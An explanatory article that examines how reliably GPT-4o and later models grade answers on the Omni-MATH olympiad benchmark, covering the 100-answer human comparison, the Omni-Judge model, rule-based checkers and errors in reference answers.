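# How reliably GPT-4-class models grade olympiad mathematics, measured against human annotators

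## What is graded, and who or what does the grading

A mathematical olympiad is a contest in which students, mostly of secondary-school age, work on a few hard problems that require an idea more than a known method. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AI researchers use problems from such contests to measure how well language models reason, and often use another language model to mark the answers. The best-known evidence that this works concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song et al., 2024) found that GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of graduate students on 98 of 100 answers, and from then on treated it as "a reliable proxy of human judgment". How much this result shows depends first on what GPT-4o was marking.

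### Final answers and full solutions

One problem in the Omni-MATH collection asks for all nonnegative integers x, y, z and w that satisfy 2ˣ·3ʸ − 5ᶻ·7ʷ = 1. The final answer is the four quadruples (1, 1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1). These are easy to check, since they give 6 − 5, 36 − 35, 2 − 1 and 8 − 7. A full solution must also prove that no other quadruple works, which is the hard part. IMO markers read the whole argument, and a contestant who handed in only the list would earn little credit.

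AI research has both kinds of task. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training the Nemotron models for olympiads, asks the model for an answer and a rigorous proof that it is valid. The olympiad benchmark *RIMO* (2025) splits a proof into sub-problems, and under its grading instructions a step fails if it contains any error, gap or unjustified claim. Most benchmarks grade only the final answer, because comparing two short expressions is far easier than checking an argument, so a model that finds the four quadruples by trying small numbers, and proves nothing, gets full marks.

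Mixing up the two tasks causes grading errors. Gao and colleagues told their annotators to discard proof problems, but when Ballon, Algaba and colleagues rechecked the collection for *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026), they found 115 still in it. One asks the solver to prove or disprove that a circle with a certain property exists, and the stored answer is "Proven: such a circle S exists". GPT-5 answered "True" and supplied a proof, but the automatic grader marked it wrong on the grounds that "True" did not mean the same thing as the stored answer.

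The problem whose answer is four quadruples can illustrate the common terms in work on grading. The *solver* is the model that attempts the problem. The *reference answer* is the list that the benchmark stores. The *grader*, which papers also call a judge or verifier, is the model or program that marks the solver's answer right or wrong. If the solver gives the right four quadruples in a different order and the grader rejects them for that reason, the result is a *false negative*, a correct answer marked wrong. If the solver finds only three and the grader accepts the answer, the result is a *false positive*. To learn how often a grader makes each error, researchers have people mark a sample of answers and compare the grader's verdicts with theirs. The human verdict, which researchers treat as the truth, is the *gold label*. This test of the grader instead of the solver is called a *meta-evaluation*.

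### The Omni-MATH collection

Omni-MATH appeared in October 2024 and contains 4,428 problems, all text-only and in English. Gao and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They took 3,242 problems from contest websites, 888 from the user forum of the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website for competition mathematics, and 298 from the AoPS wiki.

"Olympiad-level" is a generous description of the collection. The IMO and its lists of proposed problems supply 308 problems. More than half the collection, 2,281 problems, comes from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, an American competition. Another 682 come from the Pascal, Cayley and Fermat contests, which Gao and colleagues themselves class as introductory.

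Each problem has a difficulty rating on a scale that runs up to 10. The collection uses the AoPS rating for the contest where there is one. For the other contests, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o assign ratings, with rated problems as examples. They describe level 1 as comparable in difficulty to GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and level 2 as comparable to MATH, an older benchmark of mostly easier competition questions. The range of difficulty matters when quoting an average, because GPT-4o solved 88% of the level 1 problems and 16% of those at level 9.

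### A person, a program or a model

The obvious grader is a person who knows the mathematics. People can recognise a correct answer in almost any form and notice when the reference answer is wrong, but they are slow. Gao and colleagues tested 15 models on the full collection, producing about 66,000 answers. At one minute each, marking them would take about 1,100 hours. Stanford CRFM (2025), the university's centre for research on large AI models, says that grading a modern benchmark can take hundreds of annotator hours, or cost thousands of dollars when a strong language model does it.

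Rule-based grading takes almost no compute. The solver must put its final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command. A program extracts the answer, tidies the notation and compares it with the reference answer, either as text or with computer algebra, which can show that 2(n + 1) and 2n + 2 are equivalent. The method is still commonly used. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, marks olympiad problems with a checker of this type called Math-Verify. Rule-based grading is enough for some contests, such as the AIME, an American qualifying contest in which every answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

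Language models can also do the grading. In Omni-MATH, GPT-4o received the problem, the reference answer and the solver's complete text. It had to copy out the solver's final answer, declare TRUE or FALSE on whether that answer meant the same as the reference answer, and briefly justify the verdict. Its instructions, which came with some worked examples, were to treat the reference answer as always correct and to count an almost correct answer as FALSE. GPT-4o was allowed to ignore the intermediate steps and look only at the boxed answer.

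GPT-4o was given the correct answer, so it did not have to solve the problems itself. This is how a model that solved only 30% of Omni-MATH could plausibly grade the other models' attempts. Having the answer helps a lot when both answers are numbers, but less when two expressions look different and the grader must do some mathematics to tell whether they are equivalent.

The grading instructions also determine what counts as "correct", and they differ between current graders. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) tells its grader to judge mathematical equivalence rather than surface form, but to reject decimal approximations of exact answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, includes a grading prompt that permits only trivial formatting changes, such as different punctuation. If the benchmark answer is 2n + 2, an answer of 2(n + 1) should pass under the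 instructions in *Routes of Reasoning* but could well fail under MathArena's.

### Why rules were not enough

Gao and colleagues used a model to grade answers to Omni-MATH problems because the answers vary in format. According to their survey, MathOdyssey and OlympicArena already used GPT-4 for some or all of their grading, while GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench relied on rules. In a random sample of 200 Omni-MATH problems, 74% had answers that rules can extract easily, made up of 95 numbers, 51 single formulas and 2 tuples. Of the other 52 answers, 34 were free text, 9 were functions, 8 combined several formulas and 1 combined several functions.

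Gao and colleagues graded the answers of one solver, OpenAI's o1-mini, to all 4,428 problems twice, once by rules and once with GPT-4o. Comparing the two sets of grades gives an idea of how much bad marking on a quarter of the benchmark affects the results.

| | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: correct | 2,053 | 66 |
| Rules: wrong | 545 | 1,764 |

o1-mini solved 48% of the problems according to the program and 59% according to GPT-4o. The program's rules may not explain the whole gap, because some of the 545 answers that only GPT-4o accepted may be false positives, and the paper reports no human check of them. It does report a check of the 66 answers that only the program accepted. In 30 of those, the program failed to read either answer and marked the two resulting empty strings as equal.

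One solution is to keep the rules and drop the problems with awkward answer formats. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) does this with Omni-MATH, leaving out problems whose reference answer describes a family of solutions, such as all integers whose prime factors have a certain form. Gao and colleagues provide a subset for rule-based grading, Omni-MATH-Rule, with 2,821 problems. It omits 1,607 problems, or 36% of the collection, compared with the 26% that had awkward formats in the sample of 200. The seven solvers for which they list both scores rank in the same order under rules on the subset and under GPT-4o on the full set. This is only partly reassuring, because the subset excludes any problem on which the rules and GPT-4o disagreed about o1-mini's answer.

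Many researchers now combine the methods. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) grades Omni-MATH with computer algebra, then text matching, and falls back on a language model. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) matches mathematical answers symbolically and uses a language model only when the reference answer is a free-form description that no program can verify. The language model then grades only the hardest cases, so its accuracy on an ordinary mix of answers may overstate its accuracy on these.

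### GPT-4-class graders in late 2026

"GPT-4-class" here means GPT-4, GPT-4o and rivals of similar ability, which answer without first reasoning at length. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o solved 30.5% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.2%, while o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that do reason at length, solved 52.6% and 60.5%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates the mathematical ability of many models on a common scale, where higher is better. It puts GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo at about −1.4, a 2023 version of GPT-4 at −1.85, and the later open model gpt-oss-120b at 0.32.

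The best model tested in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (May 2026) solved up to 91% of the Omni-MATH problems without help, about three times GPT-4o's score. Newer models are also used as graders. For example, the fallback grader in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* is gpt-5.6-luna, a 2026 model. Someone designing a benchmark today has little reason to choose GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's verdicts are still in use, however. Every score in the main results of the Omni-MATH paper is a count of answers that GPT-4o accepted, so any comparison between those scores and a new model's is affected by its grading mistakes. Omni-MATH is also still used as a hard test; *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) runs its experiments on a cleaned version with 4,181 problems. Graders of this generation have not entirely disappeared from new benchmarks either. *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with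 several images each, names "GPT-4-mini" as an example of the model that compares a solver's answer with the official one.

Because paying for GPT-4o to grade every answer is expensive, Gao and colleagues used about 17,600 of its judgments to train Omni-Judge, a small open model that anyone can run. Omni-Judge learned to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts, including any mistakes. In January 2026, Ballon and colleagues were still using it to grade answers from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and three other leading models of 2025, to compare it with a newer grader.

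The evidence on training data is more mixed. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o chose the better and worse responses used to train another model, but the work concerns judging in general, not olympiad mathematics. In a conference poster, Gao and colleagues list Big-Math, DeepScaleR and DeepMath-103K among the projects that have adopted Omni-MATH for training. They do not say that these three projects used GPT-4o's verdicts, and the projects could have used only the problems and reference answers.

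## The 2024 test of GPT-4o against graduate students

Most of the evidence that GPT-4o grades Omni-MATH answers reliably comes from one small test. Earlier benchmarks had used GPT-4 as a grader, but Gao and colleagues considered it unsettled whether such graders were reliable on olympiad problems. They had people label 100 answers and counted how often GPT-4o gave the same verdict.

### The sample and the result

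The 100 answers came from three solvers, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Qwen2.5-MATH-72b and GPT-4o itself, and covered a range of difficulty levels. The solvers are fairly close in strength, having solved 26%, 36% and 30% of the full benchmark respectively. Two doctoral students and two master's students labelled 50 answers each, so every answer had two labels.

The students and GPT-4o both had to decide whether each answer agreed with the reference answer. Neither had to check that the reference answer was correct, so the test can measure how well GPT-4o compares two answers but can't detect mistakes in the benchmark.

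GPT-4o matched the gold labels on 98 of the 100 answers, which Gao and colleagues said surprised them. Omni-Judge matched on 86, so it made seven times as many errors as GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues still recommended it as a cheap tool for quick evaluation during model development.

### GPT-4o's instructions

The grading prompt is written in the voice of a teacher who has to mark a student's work. GPT-4o must reply with a short report under three headings.

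Under the first heading, GPT-4o copies out the student's final answer, which should be in a box. If there is none, it writes "None" and the verdict is FALSE. Gao and colleagues limited most solvers to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the two o1 models to 4,096, so a solver that reached its limit mid-calculation failed. A grader and a human can easily agree on such cases, so any in the sample would have raised the agreement figure.

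Under the second heading, GPT-4o must write TRUE if the two answers have the same meaning, "even when expressed with different wording or format", and FALSE if they don't. It cannot give partial credit or say that it is unsure.

The justification comes last, after the verdict. GPT-4o writes its reply from beginning to end and does no long reasoning beforehand, so when comparing two expressions takes several lines of algebra, it has nowhere to do that algebra before judging whether they are equivalent.

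The prompt ends with some rules, three of which affect the marking:

- The reference answer is always correct. Without this rule, GPT-4o might often overrule a correct reference answer in favour of its own wrong one. The cost is that it must reject a correct answer when the reference answer is wrong. Ballon and colleagues found such a case with a newer grader, GPT-5 mini, which had a similar rule. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs and omits others, such as (9, 2), where 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete description of the pairs, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong.
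- An answer with a minor mistake is FALSE. The prompt is therefore lenient about form and strict about content, and GPT-4o has to tell which kind of difference it is looking at. "All integers from 2 upwards" and "all integers except 1" differ only in form if the problem is about positive integers. If zero is allowed, one of them is wrong.
- GPT-4o can concentrate on the box and ignore the intermediate steps, so a correct answer passes even if it follows from a false argument.

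The prompt also includes worked examples (few-shot prompting). The three that appear in the paper all end in FALSE. In one, the student answers 216, but the reference answer is 432. In another, the student claims that a player, Susana, has a winning strategy in a game that can go on forever. In the third, the student gives no final answer. Gao and colleagues shortened the prompt for publication, so the full version may also contain an example of an accepted answer.

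The example with 432 doesn't quite follow the rules, which allow GPT-4o to ignore the student's working. The problem asks how many four-digit numbers begin with 1 and have exactly two identical digits, and the model justification comments on the working by explaining that the student counted only the numbers in which 1 is the repeated digit.

Gao and colleagues also describe two successes on answers that a simple program would misgrade. One problem asks for which positive integers m there is a prime that never divides nᵐ − m, whatever integer n is. The reference answer is "m ≠ 1" and the solver wrote that every m ≥ 2 works. GPT-4o accepted this, correctly reasoning that the two are equivalent for positive integers. It also accepted a solver's four quadruples for the equation 2ˣ·3ʸ − 5ᶻ·7ʷ = 1, which were in a different order from the reference answer. Gao and colleagues chose these cases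 as illustrations, so they don't show how often GPT-4o succeeds on such answers.

### Training Omni-Judge

Omni-Judge is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *Omni Judge*, it was trained on the 17,618 GPT-4o evaluations in two passes. Given a problem, a reference answer and a solution, it learned to produce the same kind of report as GPT-4o, with an extracted answer, a verdict and a justification. This step used no human labels.

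An example on the model card shows how much Omni-Judge relies on the reference answer. The problem is to find the smallest positive integer n that makes √(100 + √n) + √(100 − √n) an integer. The student answers 9216, which gives 16, but the smaller number 6156 also gives an integer, 18. Omni-Judge compares 9216 with the reference answer, 6156, and writes FALSE without needing to solve the problem.

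Gao and colleagues tested Omni-Judge on 2,220 answers to problems outside its training data, this time treating GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. Omni-Judge agreed with 91.3% of those verdicts. They had also trained versions based on two older Llama models. The table shows how often the versions based on the oldest and newest Llama models agreed with GPT-4o on each solver's answers, next to the share of that solver's answers that GPT-4o accepted on the full benchmark.

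| Solver | Accepted by GPT-4o | Agreement, Llama 2 version | Agreement, Llama 3.1 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 19.1% | 31.5% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 25.8% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| NuminaMATH-72B | 28.5% | 31.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7b | 33.2% | 35.9% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-72b | 36.2% | 37.3% | 93.3% |
| o1-preview | 52.6% | 55.0% | 91.3% |
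| o1-mini | 60.5% | 63.1% | 91.8% |

The Llama 2 version wrote a readable report 99% of the time but agreed with GPT-4o on only 45.5% of all answers, which is worse than tossing a coin. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that models learn the format first and need a stronger base model to learn to judge. The table suggests that the Llama 2 version accepted nearly every answer from five of the eight solvers. For those five, its agreement with GPT-4o is within three points of the share of answers GPT-4o accepted, which is about what a grader that accepted nearly everything would produce.

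The Llama 3.1 version, which became Omni-Judge, is much better. It also works well on solvers that contributed nothing to its training data. Its agreement averages 93% on answers from the three such solvers, Mathstral, NuminaMATH and Qwen2.5-MATH-72b, and 90% on answers from the other five. It ranked the eight solvers in the same order as GPT-4o did.

The 91% figure is Omni-Judge's rate of agreement with GPT-4o. Its accuracy measured against human judgments was 86%, in a sample of 100 answers. Omni-Judge made 14 errors in that sample and GPT-4o made 2, so the two graders agreed on between 84% and 88% of the answers, a few points below the 91%. With so few answers, the difference could be due to chance, or the sample could have been harder than the larger test set. In 2026 Ballon and colleagues compared Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini on GPT-5's answers. The two graders disagreed on about 8% of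 them, and in a sample of those disagreements Omni-Judge was usually wrong.

### Gaps in the account

The largest gap is that Gao and colleagues do not say whether GPT-4o's two errors were false negatives, false positives, or one of each. The 98% figure would be the same in each case. The three solvers averaged 31% on the full benchmark, so a similar sample would contain about 31 correct answers and 69 wrong ones. GPT-4o would then have rejected about 6% of the correct answers if both errors were false negatives, or accepted about 3% of the wrong ones if both were false positives.

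The direction of the grading errors matters because some solvers' scores are very close. Qwen2-MATH-72b scored 33.7% and Qwen2.5-MATH-7b scored 33.2%, a difference of about 20 problems. Two errors per 100 answers would come to about 89 over the whole benchmark. The order stays the same if these errors affect both solvers alike, but it could change if GPT-4o grades one solver's way of writing answers slightly more leniently.

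The comparison with rule-based grading suggests that GPT-4o rarely rejects a correct answer that a program can match. Excluding the program's reading failures, GPT-4o rejected 36 of the roughly 2,090 o1-mini answers that the program matched, or 1.7%. Gao and colleagues at first took these for GPT-4o's mistakes but found several debatable; in some, GPT-4o's stated reason was that the solver had left out a condition. The comparison doesn't measure how often GPT-4o rejects correct answers that a program can't match. Handling those answers was the reason for using GPT-4o.

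Gao and colleagues also report that GPT-4o sometimes confused the student's answer with the reference answer, and that changing the worked examples in the prompt fixed this. They do not say whether they measured the 98% before or after the change. If it was before, the final grader may be better than 98%. But if they measured it afterwards and had noticed the confusion in the same 100 answers, they would have adjusted the prompt to suit the test, and the figure would be somewhat inflated.

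Finally, GPT-4o graded some of its own answers. The reference answer limits the harm, since GPT-4o is unlikely to mark its own answer of 216 correct when the reference answer is 432. The risk is greater when comparing the two answers requires some mathematics. If GPT-4o makes a mistake in simplifying an expression as a solver, it may make the same mistake when checking whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer. Separate agreement figures for the three solvers would help show whether this happened.

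### From 98 answers to "a reliable proxy"

Because GPT-4o agreed so well with the human labels, Gao and colleagues treat it as "a reliable proxy of human judgment". They do not spell out the reasoning, but it requires something like the following premises.

1. The human labels are right.
2. The percentage of matching verdicts measures what a benchmark needs from its grader.
3. The 100 answers are typical of answers to all 4,428 problems.
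4. GPT-4o recognises correct answers that are written in a different form from the reference answer.
5. GPT-4o grades other solvers' answers as accurately as it graded those of these three.

If all five conditions hold, GPT-4o's verdicts on Omni-MATH can replace a graduate student's. Any of the five can fail even if the 98% figure is accurate.

The result depends on only two disagreements between GPT-4o and the students, so the students' labels have to be very accurate. If the students mislabeled one of those two answers, GPT-4o's real error count is half of what the test recorded. If the students and GPT-4o made the same mistake, the test counted it as a success. It therefore matters how closely the two labels for each answer agreed. The students certified that an answer matched the reference answer, but readers of a benchmark score want to know whether the solver got the problem right.

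Most answers to hard problems are wrong, so a grader can reach a high agreement rate by rejecting everything. The students marked 31 of the 100 answers correct, so such a grader would have agreed with them on 69. GPT-4o agreed with them on 98, which is far higher, but its skill is better judged against a baseline of 69 than of 0.

Choosing answers across the difficulty levels makes the sample more likely to be typical, since accuracy on easy problems is weak evidence of accuracy on IMO problems. But a somewhat worse grader could still get 98 out of 100 by luck.

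The premise about different forms is necessary because a typical sample would contain few such answers. About 26 of 100 typical answers would be in formats that are awkward for rules, and if the solvers got 31% of those right, only about 8 would be correct. GPT-4o could have rejected two of those 8 and still scored 98%.

The premise about other solvers is important because the sample left out the two that came top of the benchmark, o1-mini and o1-preview. In the table above, Omni-Judge's agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 82% on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to 96% on Mathstral's, so a grader's reliability can vary considerably from one solver to another. A test with three solvers of fairly similar strength is poorly suited to detecting whether GPT-4o's reliability varies in the same way.

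A grader that makes mistakes can still rank solvers that are far apart, as long as it makes roughly the same mistakes with all of them. Omni-Judge disagreed with GPT-4o on about one answer in eleven and still produced the same ranking. GPT-4o's grading is surely good enough to show that o1-mini, which scored 61%, is better at these problems than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 26%.

Gao and colleagues, however, go further and treat GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth when testing Omni-Judge and when deciding which problems are safe for rule-based grading. In discussing the second use, they describe the agreement with people as "over 98%", although the test found exactly 98%. Their conference poster gives the figure in a sentence that does not mention the sample size, and they go on to describe the evaluation as reliable.

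The test provides no evidence that GPT-4o can mark olympiad solutions about as well as a graduate student. The students compared final answers with reference answers, and GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to skip the argument. Yet in an appendix, Gao and colleagues split solutions into steps and had GPT-4o mark each step right or wrong and explain the errors. They concluded that faulty logic was the most common kind of error among the best models. That finding depends on GPT-4o's ability to follow a mathematical argument, which the 100 labelled answers did not test.

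## What the human labels certify

The case for GPT-4o depends on the students' labels being right, but a label of "correct" can mean two things. A *matching label* means that the solver's answer agrees with the reference answer, while a *correctness label* means that the answer solves the problem. The two can differ only when the reference answer is wrong or incomplete.

Gao and colleagues' gold labels record whether a solution is "aligned with the standard answer", so the 98% figure concerns whether solutions match the reference answers. They told the students doing the labeling to rely mostly on those answers and not on their own judgment. Because the instruction was only to rely "mostly" on them, a student who noticed a mistake in a reference answer had a little room to depart from it.

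Correctness labels take more work. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) collected them for 400 answers to general-knowledge questions. Two annotators saw each question and answer without a reference and looked up the facts themselves. They disagreed on 44 answers (11%), while the Omni-MATH students disagreed on 3%. Trivia and mathematics are too different for a strict comparison, but people probably agree more easily on whether two answers match than on whether an answer is true.

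Feng and colleagues also estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset's matching labels marked incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. Both error rates should be much lower in olympiad mathematics, where most questions have a single answer that never goes out of date. The imbalance may well remain, though, because a solver seldom matches a wrong reference answer by accident. Wrong reference answers therefore mostly cause correct solvers to lose points.

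### How consistent the students were

Two students labelled each of the 100 answers "correct" or "incorrect", and before any discussion they agreed on 97. They then discussed the other three and reached a consensus, which required exactly one student to change their label in each case. With 3 changes among 200 individual labels, the students' average agreement with the final labels was 98.5%. GPT-4o matched the final labels 98% of the time, so it compared answers about as well as one student working alone. This comparison slightly favours the students, because their own labels helped determine the consensus.

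This kind of test cannot show that a grader is more reliable than the labels. If one of the 100 final labels is wrong, a perfect grader scores 99, while a grader that makes only the same mistake as the students scores 100. GPT-4o has two recorded errors, so one bad label would mean the true count is either one or three, and two bad labels would put it between zero and four.

Double labelling catches simple slips. If each student independently errs on 1.5% of answers, both will err on the same answer about once in 4,400 cases. But it doesn't catch mistakes that both students make for the same reason. They might both fail to see that two complicated expressions are equal, or both follow a wrong reference answer because Gao and colleagues had told them to use the reference answers.

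The annotators may also have seen GPT-4o's reports while they worked. Immediately after describing the annotators' three disagreements in the appendix, Gao and colleagues write that the discrepancies arose mainly because GPT-4o mistook the student's answer for the ground truth. They may have meant GPT-4o's disagreements with the labels. Read literally, however, the sentence means that GPT-4o's mistakes led two annotators to disagree, which makes sense only if they could see its reports. Gao and colleagues do not say whether they could. If they could, GPT-4o may have influenced the labels, and the agreement figure would be too high.

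### Where the reference answers came from

A matching label is only as informative as the reference answer used to assign it. Gao and colleagues had official or generally accepted solutions for 80% of Omni-MATH, the problems from contest websites and the AoPS wiki. Their annotators checked that the stored answers agreed with those solutions.

The 888 problems from the AoPS forum needed more care because anyone can post a solution there. Gao and colleagues began with 17,502 forum problems. They used a program to extract the final answers from the posted solutions, and discarded any problem with fewer than three answers or with answers that differed. GPT-4 rewrote the solutions in a standard format. Filtering left 1,100 problems. Four annotators, two per problem, checked whether the stored answer agreed with the most common answer on the forum. The results were consistent for 1,020 problems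 (92.7%). After removing the inconsistent cases, Gao and colleagues inspected a sample of 150 and found 146 acceptable (97.3%).

If the sample is typical, about 24 of the 888 forum problems still have a stored answer that fails the check. That is only half a percent of the whole collection. But the check compared answers with the forum, so a wrong answer posted by three users, perhaps because the later ones had read the first, will pass every stage. Annotators who found a wrong answer were told to take the correction from the source as well. Nobody had to solve a problem independently at any stage, which is understandable with thousands of olympiad problems. What Gao and colleagues call "rigorous human annotation" was therefore largely a check that answers had been copied faithfully.

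Copying can also introduce errors unrelated to the mathematics. *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark of symbolic algebra, includes a case from the older collection OlympiadBench. The task is to find y in terms of x, given log₂ x − 2 log₂ y = 2. The full solution correctly arrives at y = ½√x, but the answer field contains "½, √x", with a stray comma that turns one expression into two. A grader that receives only the answer field has to guess which answer was intended, though the slip is obvious to a person who sees the full solution.

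Correctness labels from people can still contain mistakes. *ASyMOB* describes an integration exercise from the GHOSTS collection in which an answer received 5 out of 5 even though it has a coefficient of 1/7 that should be 1/8.

### The audit of 2026

More than a year after Omni-MATH appeared, Ballon and colleagues reviewed all 4,428 of its problem statements. A mathematician at doctoral level read each one twice to check whether it contained a question, gave enough information to solve it and had an answer that a grader could compare. They edited 647 problems, or 14.6%. Many of the edits repaired typesetting, which matters little for grading. Others restored missing multiple-choice options or information from part (a) of a contest problem whose parts (b) and (c) had become separate entries.

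They also tagged 247 problems, or 5.6%, as unsuitable for comparison with a stored answer. Some problems have more than one tag.

| Tag | Problems | Difficulty for a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 115 | The stored answer is a phrase such as "Yes, proven" |
| Image | 61 | The original problem came with a figure |
| Estimation | 54 | The contest awards points for coming close |
| Should delete | 25 | The entry is a duplicate, is empty or contains its own solution, for example |

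The proofs are the most surprising inclusion, because they remained in the collection despite an instruction to discard them and a final inspection in which two further annotators removed 53 entries. A request for a proof is much easier to spot than a wrong answer.

The missing figures led to verdicts that are hard to defend. One easy problem, from the Pascal contest, asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" when x = 3, but no figure is included. GPT-5 pointed this out and asked for the diagram or the side lengths, and Omni-Judge marked the reply wrong because the reference answer is 23. GPT-5 asked for the missing material in 28 of the 61 image problems, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that the text of those 28 lacked the necessary information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

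A student following Gao and colleagues' instructions would presumably also have marked the response incorrect, since a request for a diagram does not match the reference answer, 23. That label correctly records the mismatch, but it is perverse as a judgment of the solver, who could score on such a problem only by guessing or remembering the answer from the contest.

Grading goes wrong in a similar way on estimation problems. One asks how many integers up to 1,000,000 are the product of two whole numbers a and b, where b is at least a and at most a third larger than a. GPT-5 estimated 143,498, about 10% above the exact count of 130,348. Under the contest's scoring formula, that estimate would have earned most of the points (18.44), but Omni-Judge marked it wrong.

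The tagged problems can also affect the 98% figure, since a typical sample of 100 Omni-MATH problems would include five or six of them. When a solver gives a proof or asks for a diagram, students and GPT-4o can easily agree that the response does not match the stored answer, and each such case counts as a success for GPT-4o. Some of these problems probably have no correct label. Ballon and colleagues examined 176 tagged cases on which Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed. In about 28% of them, they could not tell which grader was wrong because the case was too ambiguous or had no reference answer.

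### Wrong and incomplete reference answers

Ballon and colleagues did not systematically check the reference answers, partly because they had no independent source of truth for some of the hardest problems, but they found some bad ones while studying the graders. Two mathematicians judged which verdict was mathematically right in 100 cases where Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. They traced 14 of the disagreements to flaws in the dataset, 11 to a wrong or incomplete reference answer and three to an ambiguous problem statement. All 14 were in the cleaned set of 4,181 problems.

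The problem about mn − 1 dividing m² + n² is one of the eleven, and the stored solution shows how a plausible argument can produce an incomplete answer. It sets m² + n² = c(mn − 1) for some integer c. With n fixed, this is a quadratic equation in m:

m² − cnm + (n² + c) = 0

The two roots add up to cn, so every solution (m, n) has a partner (cn − m, n). When m is the larger number and n is more than 1, the partner is a smaller solution. Repeating this step eventually gives a solution in which one number is 1. If n = 1, then c = (m² + 1)/(m − 1) = m + 1 + 2/(m − 1), which is an integer only when m is 2 or 3, and c = 5 in both cases.

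The argument is correct up to this point, but the stored solution then lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their mirror images. These are the smallest solutions, and the same step also produces larger ones. Replacing the 1 in (1, 2) with 5·2 − 1 = 9 gives (9, 2), which the stored solution omits. Another step gives (43, 9), while (1, 3) leads to (14, 3), and the process continues indefinitely. GPT-5's answer included the rule that generates this infinite family. An annotator who checked that the stored answer agreed with the stored solution would have found nothing wrong.

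Which grader did well here depends on the label. GPT-5 mini's rejection of GPT-5's answer agrees with a matching label but contradicts a correctness label. Omni-Judge accepted the answer because the four listed pairs belong to GPT-5's family. That reasoning is poor, since it would also justify accepting "all pairs of positive integers", but the verdict happens to be mathematically right. A weaker solver that gave only the four pairs would get full marks from any grader that follows the reference answer. An incomplete reference answer can therefore cause false positives as well as false negatives when the standard is mathematical correctness.

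GPT-5 mini gave the mathematically wrong verdict in 9 of the 14 cases. It made about 12 errors in the whole sample, so mistakes in the dataset caused about three quarters of them. When a grader compares answers this accurately, mistakes in the reference answers can matter more than mistakes in the comparison.

Nobody knows how many of Omni-MATH's reference answers are wrong. Eleven were wrong in a sample of 100 drawn from the 338 problems on which the graders disagreed. At that rate, about 37 of the 338 would have wrong references, a little under 1% of the cleaned set. This is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because no one checked the problems on which the graders agreed, including any where both rejected a correct GPT-5 answer for not matching a wrong reference.

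Expert vetting does not guarantee a correct answer key, and a count of known errors can be far too low, as the research group Epoch AI found with FrontierMath, its benchmark of original problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a conservative figure. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Omni-MATH's error rate is very unlikely to be that high, because its problems come from public contests, where many contestants and coaches have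 had a chance to find mistakes, whereas FrontierMath's problems are mostly secret.

### When a match is enough

Comparing answers with a key is a legitimate task, and a grader that does it faithfully has done its job even when the key is wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) hold that when an evaluation defines correctness as agreement with a reference answer, an ideal grader should follow the reference even if its own judgment differs. This division of labour is sensible because people can check an answer key once and correct it in public, while a grader that overrules the key at its own discretion will make errors that are hard to trace.

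The reply narrows the claim. If the task is to compare answers with a key, GPT-4o is a proxy for a graduate student who has the key, not for one judging the mathematics.

It also assumes that GPT-4o follows the key, which Lee and colleagues found it often fails to do. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and asked models to grade answers against them. Half of the answers matched the reference, so guessing would score 50%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o scored 98.5% with the true references, 49.8% when the false ones were random answers of the same type, and 77.1% when they were more plausible. The graders' most serious problem was rejecting answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% when the false references were random.

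The effect is probably weaker on olympiad problems. Lee and colleagues found that it nearly disappeared when the false reference matched the model's own answer, which suggests that graders override the reference only when their own answer differs from it. GPT-4o solved only 30% of Omni-MATH, so on most of the problems it has no correct answer to use instead. It is more likely to override the reference on the easiest problems. When the reference is wrong, GPT-4o's verdict may therefore agree with the reference or with the correct mathematics, and the 98% figure gives little indication of which.

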